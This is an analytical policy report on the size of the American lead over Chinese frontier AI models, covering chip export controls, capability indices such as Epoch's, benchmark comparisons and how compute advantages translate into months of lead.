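# The United States' Lead in Frontier AI and Its Meaning for National Security

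## Background: the competitors, the models and the policies

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The United States government treats this lead as a national security asset. It wants to use the lead, above all in cyber attack and defence, and to prolong it, mainly by keeping the best chips from China. Some analysts doubt that a lead of a few months gives a government time to do much, or that export controls can preserve it for long. Others think the lead could grow to a year or two if Washington closed the gaps in its rules.

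### Models, weights and compute

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and computer code through the model, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both training and inference require computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Training uses a great deal of compute in one long effort, and inference continues to use it for as long as the model has users. A state that stole the weights of a first-rate model would therefore still need a large stock of chips to use it at scale.

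A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. A model keeps its abilities after better models surpass it, so a country that is some months behind the leader still ends up with the abilities the leader had earlier.

Developers release models in two ways. Most of the leading American companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall the model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from an American developer, points out that users can also remove its safeguards.

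### The competitors

The best-known American developers of frontier models are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for its open-weight Llama models. The main difference between these companies and their Chinese rivals is money and the chips it buys. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), given to a House committee in April 2026, sets out the budgets. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, a figure they have since raised. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend a little over $53 billion in three years.

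The hardware behind the American lead is only partly American. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most developers want, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The United States can keep the best chips from China only as long as Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperate.

On the Chinese side, the start-up DeepSeek has a reputation for getting good results from little compute. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is another start-up that publishes its models' weights. ByteDance, which built TikTok, is much richer than the start-ups and also trains large models. Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. He attributes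 the gap to a shortage of compute, which he traces to export controls and limited capital.

These companies do not lack talent. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Even Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls on them, credits China with world-class researchers, cheap and abundant energy and plenty of data. In GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the political analyst Ian Bremmer gives China the advantage in open models, power generation, popular support for AI and the use of AI in government and industry. He gives the United States the advantage in capital and compute, and thinks the race would be much closer without its advantage in compute.

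The clearest sign of China's strength in open models is how widely they are used. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, according to Chan, and Qwen has replaced Llama as the model developers most often build on. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. But downloads are a weak guide to revenue. Anthropic observes that large businesses still prefer closed models and that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best work private.

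Other states matter mostly as suppliers, customers or partners. Europe has ASML and one well-known model developer, France's Mistral AI, but nothing at the scale of the American companies. Japan makes chipmaking equipment and materials, and some Japanese teams build products on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have the capital and energy for very large data centres and want American chips to fill them.

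### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before transferring goods, software or technology to a foreign place or person. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a control is not in itself a ban. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) explains that different American statutes cover different categories of goods, including weapons and nuclear materials. Advanced chips count as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority to control exports of these items, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the regulations.

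An exporter may need a licence because of the product or because of the buyer. The Commerce Control List names products, and whether a listed product needs a licence depends largely on the destination country. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) traces the list to February 1997, when its purpose was to stop goods from reaching programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who is listed.

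Listing a company requires sellers to apply for a licence for the items its entry specifies, often everything under BIS's jurisdiction, but does not outlaw all business with the company. Officials usually review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to. The same presumption applied to exports of the best AI chips to China from October 2022. President Trump relaxed it in December 2025 for one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), and the Commerce Department moved to judging applications case by case. A change in how officials review applications can therefore matter as much as a change in what the rules cover.

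The Entity List names specific legal entities, so a company can avoid its restrictions by reorganising. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American companies. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this loophole with a rule that extended each listing to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025).

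American export controls also apply abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory may need a BIS licence for goods it makes with American technology or equipment. BIS widened this rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from producing chips for Huawei. Inside the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict two families of Anthropic's models.

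BIS does not always decide the content of the rules it signs. In November 2026, it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries through a rule it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

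### What the states compete over

Politicians and journalists usually speak of an "AI race", often with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the prize: a hypothetical system that could outthink the smartest humans. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, object that there are at least five races. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, and Jim Mitre works at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American defence establishment. Their list runs as follows:

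- the race to innovate, which is the familiar contest to build the best model;
- the race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- the race to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption;
- the race to shape the world's AI infrastructure, from chips and data centres to technical standards;
- the race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety to keep up, and which both ought to avoid.

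They judge that the United States has a narrow and fragile lead in innovation and a far more precarious position in the other four. They argue that American security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to new models, whereas the Chinese state can direct commercial technology into military use. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to poorer countries that American investors neglect.

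Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic upheaval). This overlaps heavily with Kahl and Mitre's account, but the emphasis differs. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because better models drive adoption and sales as well as military power. That ranking also suits its business, which is building the most capable models. Kahl and Mitre doubt that reaching a capability first will prove decisive once other countries can get similar models, and they expect whoever uses the technology best to win. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that China could overcome its deficit if it adopted slightly weaker models faster.

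How much the two accounts differ depends on how quickly a government can put a new model to use. Anthropic asserts that a regime in control of a new military capability could field it within weeks. If so, even a short lead matters a good deal. But with the slow procurement that Kahl and Mitre describe in Washington, most of such a lead would be gone before the Pentagon had the model running.

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage instead, though its paper also describes "locking in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which seems to imply a finish line. Chan objects to the word because he thinks the two countries have different goals. He says Chinese policymakers care less about AGI than about cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, robots and other physical uses, and a domestic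 chip industry that American controls cannot affect. A country with those aims can trail at the frontier for years without thinking that it has lost.

This report focuses on the contest over model capability, the one in which the United States is clearly ahead and which it tries to influence through controls on chips and models. The report covers adoption and exports where they affect the value of a lead in capability.

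### Turning points, 2022–2026

The dates of the chip controls up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service.

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts sales to China of advanced computing chips and of the equipment for making them.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the earlier limits.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and closed model weights; the Trump administration abandons it in May.
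- **August 2025:** BIS approves two weaker American AI chips for sale in China, on terms that give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- **January 2026:** The Federal Register (2026) publishes the conditions for licensing sales of certain more advanced chips to China.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected partners only.
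- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person gets access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, an order set out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi agree to open a channel on AI safety, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
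- **November 2026:** A BIS rule takes effect on overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, with the details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

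## How the size of the lead is measured

Analysts usually state the American lead in months, and most of their recent estimates fall between four and nine. The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests and partly because "months behind" can mean two things.

### Two kinds of lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. If a Chinese model released in July performs like an American model released in February, the backward-looking lag is five months. Both models exist, so testers can measure it. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can measure that in advance, and forecasts depend on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development. Published figures are therefore usually backward-looking, as the pseudonymous Substack analyst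 scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The backward-looking lag measures how dated a rival's best model is, but a government that wants to know how long it will have a new capability to itself needs the forward-looking lag.

Suppose the leader is g points ahead on some scale of capability and gains a steady r points a year, while the follower gains a steady s points a year. The backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, is then g/r years. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, is g/s years. For example, if the gap is 6 points, the leader gains 18 points a year and the follower gains 12, the backward-looking lag is four months and the forward-looking lag is six months.

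The two lags also diverge when the leader makes a sudden jump. An unusually strong American model lengthens the forward-looking lag on the day it appears but does not change the backward-looking lag, which depends only on when American models passed the level that Chinese models have now.

Progress comes in separate releases, and two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can use the release dates of the American models just below and just above the Chinese one as limits, or can fit a smooth line through each country's best models and compare the lines. The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. A reading from the day before a major Chinese release can therefore be months larger than one from the day after.

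### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst needs a common scale to compare a July model with a February one. Scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, don't provide that scale, because 60 per cent on a hard benchmark shows greater capability than 60 per cent on an easy one. Developers also report results on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, handles both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together.

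The calculation goes as follows:

1. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A model can have gaps in its record.
2. Each benchmark has two unknown numbers. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent. Its slope is how steeply scores rise with capability, and so how well the benchmark separates models of similar strength.
3. Each model has one unknown number, its capability.
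4. A formula predicts the score of any model on any benchmark from these three numbers.
5. A fitting procedure searches for the difficulties, slopes and capabilities that bring all the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores.

The formula is:

predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, a model at 155 about 73 per cent and a model at 160 about 88 per cent. If the slope were 0.5, the model at 155 would score 92 per cent. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so two models with different capabilities will get almost the same score on a benchmark that is far too easy for both.

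Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which scaling01 uses for a quick check of the method. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty a little under 130 on Anthropic's scale. The older model Claude 3 Opus has a slightly lower capability, so the formula predicts a score just under 50 per cent. The model actually scored 50.4 per cent.

The units are arbitrary. In Epoch's tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, so old models' scores also change. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in an edition from the end of 2025 and 146.5 in one from May 2026. Comparing two models' scores from different editions is therefore a mistake. A single score also hides differences between skills, since a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at mathematics may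 have the same score as one with the opposite profile.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The time between the two dates is the lag. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

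A later calculation by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the average lag was four months, under a lenient rule for ties. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

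### A worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Its benchmark results revived the argument over whether China had caught up. Epoch had not yet scored the model, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The calculation used results that Epoch and Moonshot had published on tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge, chess and office work, among others.

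In the edition of the index that scaling01 used, this puts Kimi K3 slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and clearly below GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, 161 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days before it. The backward-looking lag is therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months, and probably near 5.3 because Kimi K3 is so close to GPT-5.3-Codex. Fitting smooth lines through each country's best models gives a lag of 6.1 months.

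That range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates the uncertainty. The confidence interval around Kimi K3's score is more than four points wide. OpenAI gains about 14 points a year on scaling01's trend lines, so the uncertainty in the score alone equals between three and four months of progress.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimates when a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score either, but converting its score on Anthropic's version of the index gives about 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the date could fall between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, a lag of roughly 9 to 14 months. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach 161 sooner, after 8.6 and 8.8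 months.

The forward-looking lag of 11 months is about twice the backward-looking lag of five. Mythos Preview was far above anything China had, and Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, its Chinese rivals. But the 11-month figure is much less certain than the five-month one. It depends on a converted score, whose error is not included in the quoted range, and on the assumption that Chinese progress continues on its current trend. The starting date is also debatable. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, though possibly not the same one, and counting from then would add six weeks.

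### Why Kimi K3 looked nearly level

Much of the excitement in July came from another index. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests of economically useful tasks into an Intelligence Index scored from 0 to 100. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Kimi K3 at its launch. An August article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, reports scores of 60 for Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5.

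When scaling01 repeated the lag calculation on this index, the result was 1.2 to 1.6 months. The limits match the ages of two Anthropic models on the day Kimi K3 came out, 37 days for Fable 5 and 49 days for Opus 4.8.

The weighting explains a good part of the difference. Short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at both. Moonshot's own launch results had a similar emphasis, with 24 of the 35 benchmarks testing vision or agentic work and none testing cyber skills, biology or long documents. But on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

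Artificial Analysis also sets the weights by hand, without considering how hard each benchmark is or how well it separates strong models. For that reason, scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That may be almost all that matters to a company choosing a model for its office software, but the index is a poor guide to which country has the most capable model.

The forecast also depends on the choice of index. If the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch's index, scaling01 finds no date at which the trends cross.

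### Public tests and private tests

Developers can train their models towards a public benchmark because they know what is in it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on Z.ai's model, says mild forms of this are standard at a remarkable number of companies, many of which buy training data for benchmarks on which they trail. American developers do it too, so the practice distorts the measured gap only if one side does more of it. Epoch AI has some evidence that open-weight models compare less well with closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones, and suggests that developers of open-weight models pursue public scores more aggressively.

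The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, measured the effect when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). It used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, two of which contained material that developers could not have trained on. The model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests, but was about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose.

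CAISI uses a simpler item-response formula than Epoch. It leaves out the slope and works with individual tasks, so the chance that a model solves a task is σ(capability − difficulty). It scales the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so it is not disinterested, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

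The best Chinese model changes quickly. CAISI (2025) gave that title to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 had taken it by April. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months. Individual benchmarks gave very different impressions, as these percentages from CAISI's assessment show:

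| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

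In mathematics, all four models answer nearly everything correctly, and the small differences mean little. GLM-5.2 even scores higher than Mythos Preview. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 gets about half of Mythos Preview's score. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

In one respect, these results make the American models look better than the versions ordinary customers get, which refuse more requests. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do.

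### The lag in cyber skills

Governments worry most about cyber attack and defence, and here the testers disagree somewhat. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, GLM-5.2 only equalled Claude Opus 4.5, as scaling01 notes. That model dates from November 2025, so the lag on this test is nearer seven months than four.

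The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. When the leading models improve very fast, a model only five months behind them may be much less capable than the newest one. For a defender who has to face the newest model, the gap in ability is a more useful measure than the lag in months.

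### Unreleased models and the cost of a task

Testers can compare only the models they have access to. Epoch scores only models with enough public results, and it warns that closed developers withhold some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If American companies withhold more than Chinese ones, the published lag is smaller than the real one. In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic already had stronger successors and were delaying them because the legal position was unclear. That would explain part of Kimi K3's apparent success, though the evidence was indirect. Longer safety testing in the United States might hide another month of the American lead.

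Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risk. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says it is quite possible that Chinese developers have very good private models, and calls it arrogant to assume otherwise. Outsiders have no good way to tell which side is holding back more.

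Most scores also don't account for cost. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored three points higher than GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, but cost $2.34 for an average task, compared with $0.68. CAISI looked for American models similar to DeepSeek V4 in ability and price and found only one, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. A ranking by value for money would therefore favour China more than a ranking by ability.

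But a model with a low price can still use a lot of resources. scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals and is probably much larger than Opus 4.8, which it beats on some benchmarks. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of such a model, and more slowly. By this argument, an index that ignores efficiency understates the American lead. CAISI's tests partly account for efficiency because they limit how much text a model may process on agentic tasks, but the limit may also hide what a wordy model could do if it were allowed more text.

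### Gaps stated in per cent

Some of the most quoted figures measure gaps in benchmark scores rather than lags in time. According to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Axios cites Stanford University's AI Index for the view that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality.

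Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising and how hard the tests are. The gap also tends to shrink as both sides approach full marks. On CAISI's school mathematics test, GLM-5.2 was within one point of GPT-5.5, but across all the tests it performed at the level of a six-month-old model. The percentage gap can therefore reach a record low while the lag in months hardly changes.

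Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently found Chinese models behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. She thinks many people are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's success, and that they confuse the contest over model capability with China's strengths in electricity, talent and adoption.

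### Readings from November and December 2026

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if new barriers to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, slow Chinese developers further. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. It does not show a calculation for the nine-month figure.

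The article's most striking numbers come from the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. In August, only three points had separated Claude Opus 5 from Kimi K3. Since then, American companies had released better models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests and added some on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The published scores do not separate these two effects, so the jump from three points to 18 does not measure how much the lead grew.

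Estimates in months changed much less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that found a gap of six or seven months. At the start of December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated that the best Chinese models matched American models from six and a half months earlier, across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also gives a lag of six to seven months, and adds that it would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. All three estimates of the current lag may well come from Epoch's index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk articles, both from December, also argue that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and a longer lag would support that argument.

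The lead has plausibly widened somewhat since July. Kimi K3 was about five months behind at its release, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But the difference between five months and six or seven is smaller than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, and some of it could reflect the time since the last big Chinese release. A nine-month lead would not be unprecedented. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, already put the lead at six to nine months in June, and Epoch recorded longer lags in 2024. The best-supported figure for the end of 2026 is a backward-looking estimate of six or seven months. Nine months is a projection that depends on how good the next models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are and when they arrive.

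## How computing power produces the lead

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and most analysts think this accounts for more of the lead than talent, electricity or data do. But each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so even a large advantage in compute produces only a modest lead. The most quoted estimate is that 16 times as much compute puts a country about 13 months ahead.

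### What developers do with the compute

The most familiar use of extra compute is a larger training run, in which a model with more weights learns from more text. The model makes fewer errors in predicting text as the run grows, but each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again. For example, if ten times the compute cuts errors by a fifth, cutting the remaining errors by a fifth takes a hundred times the original compute, and doing so again takes a thousand times. Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws.

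Developers also need compute to find out what to build. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes. Most of the compute that AI developers pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with small budgets, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

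Reinforcement learning has recently become one of the largest expenses. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. This takes a lot of compute because each attempt requires running the model, often at length, and many attempts fail. American companies now use more than half of their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The training seems to have sped up progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, an acceleration that roughly coincides with the rise of reinforcement learning.

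A country with few chips can still produce an occasional excellent model. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI hardware, argued in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in April 2025 that export controls have more effect on a whole industry than on a single training run. A Chinese developer that uses most of its chips for one big run has fewer left for experiments and customers.

### From a compute ratio to months

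To convert a compute advantage into months of lead, an analyst needs to know how fast effective compute is growing. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer uses four times as much computing power as a year ago, and better methods get three times as much out of it, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of g every year. After t years, the follower has g^t times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides and converting years to months gives:

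lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal here, because both sides grow at the same rate.

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which amounts to a lead of about 13 months based on the past relation between compute and capability. These two figures imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (16^(12/13) ≈ 13). Because this growth rate is derived from them, it can't be used to check them independently.

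At that rate, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.2 months to the lead, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. The table gives the lead in months for other ratios and growth rates.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | 8-fold growth a year | 13-fold growth a year | 20-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
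| 16 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 22.6 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

Most estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute come from analysts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a financial news site, cites Epoch data from September that give the United States nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China just over 14 per cent, or about five to one. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one in *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), who work at the Institute for Progress, put it at ten to one in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

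The sources disagree partly about what to count. ChinaTalk describes the 16-fold advantage as a gap between the top developers, including the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. 80,000 Hours describes it as a gap between the two countries, which is hard to reconcile with national shares of five to one. ChinaTalk's reading is more plausible, because a few American companies control a very large share of their country's chips.

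The choice of compute ratio determines how much of the lag other factors must explain. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If compute alone predicts a lag of 13 months, something else must have closed about six of them, and the Institute credits distillation with roughly that much. A ratio of seven leaves only about two months to explain, and a ratio of five leaves almost none. The popular claim that copying closes half the gap therefore depends on using the highest of the four estimates.

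China could also narrow the lead without obtaining new chips, by pooling the ones it has. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that the lead depends on the compute available to one project, and that both countries divide their chips among many companies. In the group's scenario, China gathers 10 per cent of the world's AI compute into one national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The American company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which the formula converts into a lead of two or three months.

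### Chips, memory and money

The United States leads China by much more in AI chip production than in the number of AI chips it has. Fist and colleagues estimated in August that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours estimated about 50 times as much in December. These estimates make sense only if they include the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for American designers. On that basis, China's total output, including that of Huawei, its leading chip designer, is 1 or 2 per cent of the American total. Huawei's output could be a slightly higher percentage of Nvidia's alone, since Nvidia is not the only American designer.

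One bottleneck is lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. According to 80,000 Hours, the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, uses older equipment, much of it also foreign. The AI Futures Project says that more of SMIC's chips are defective and that the working ones perform worse. Using estimates from 2024, the group expected significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its rules poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

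The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. A fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of it. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

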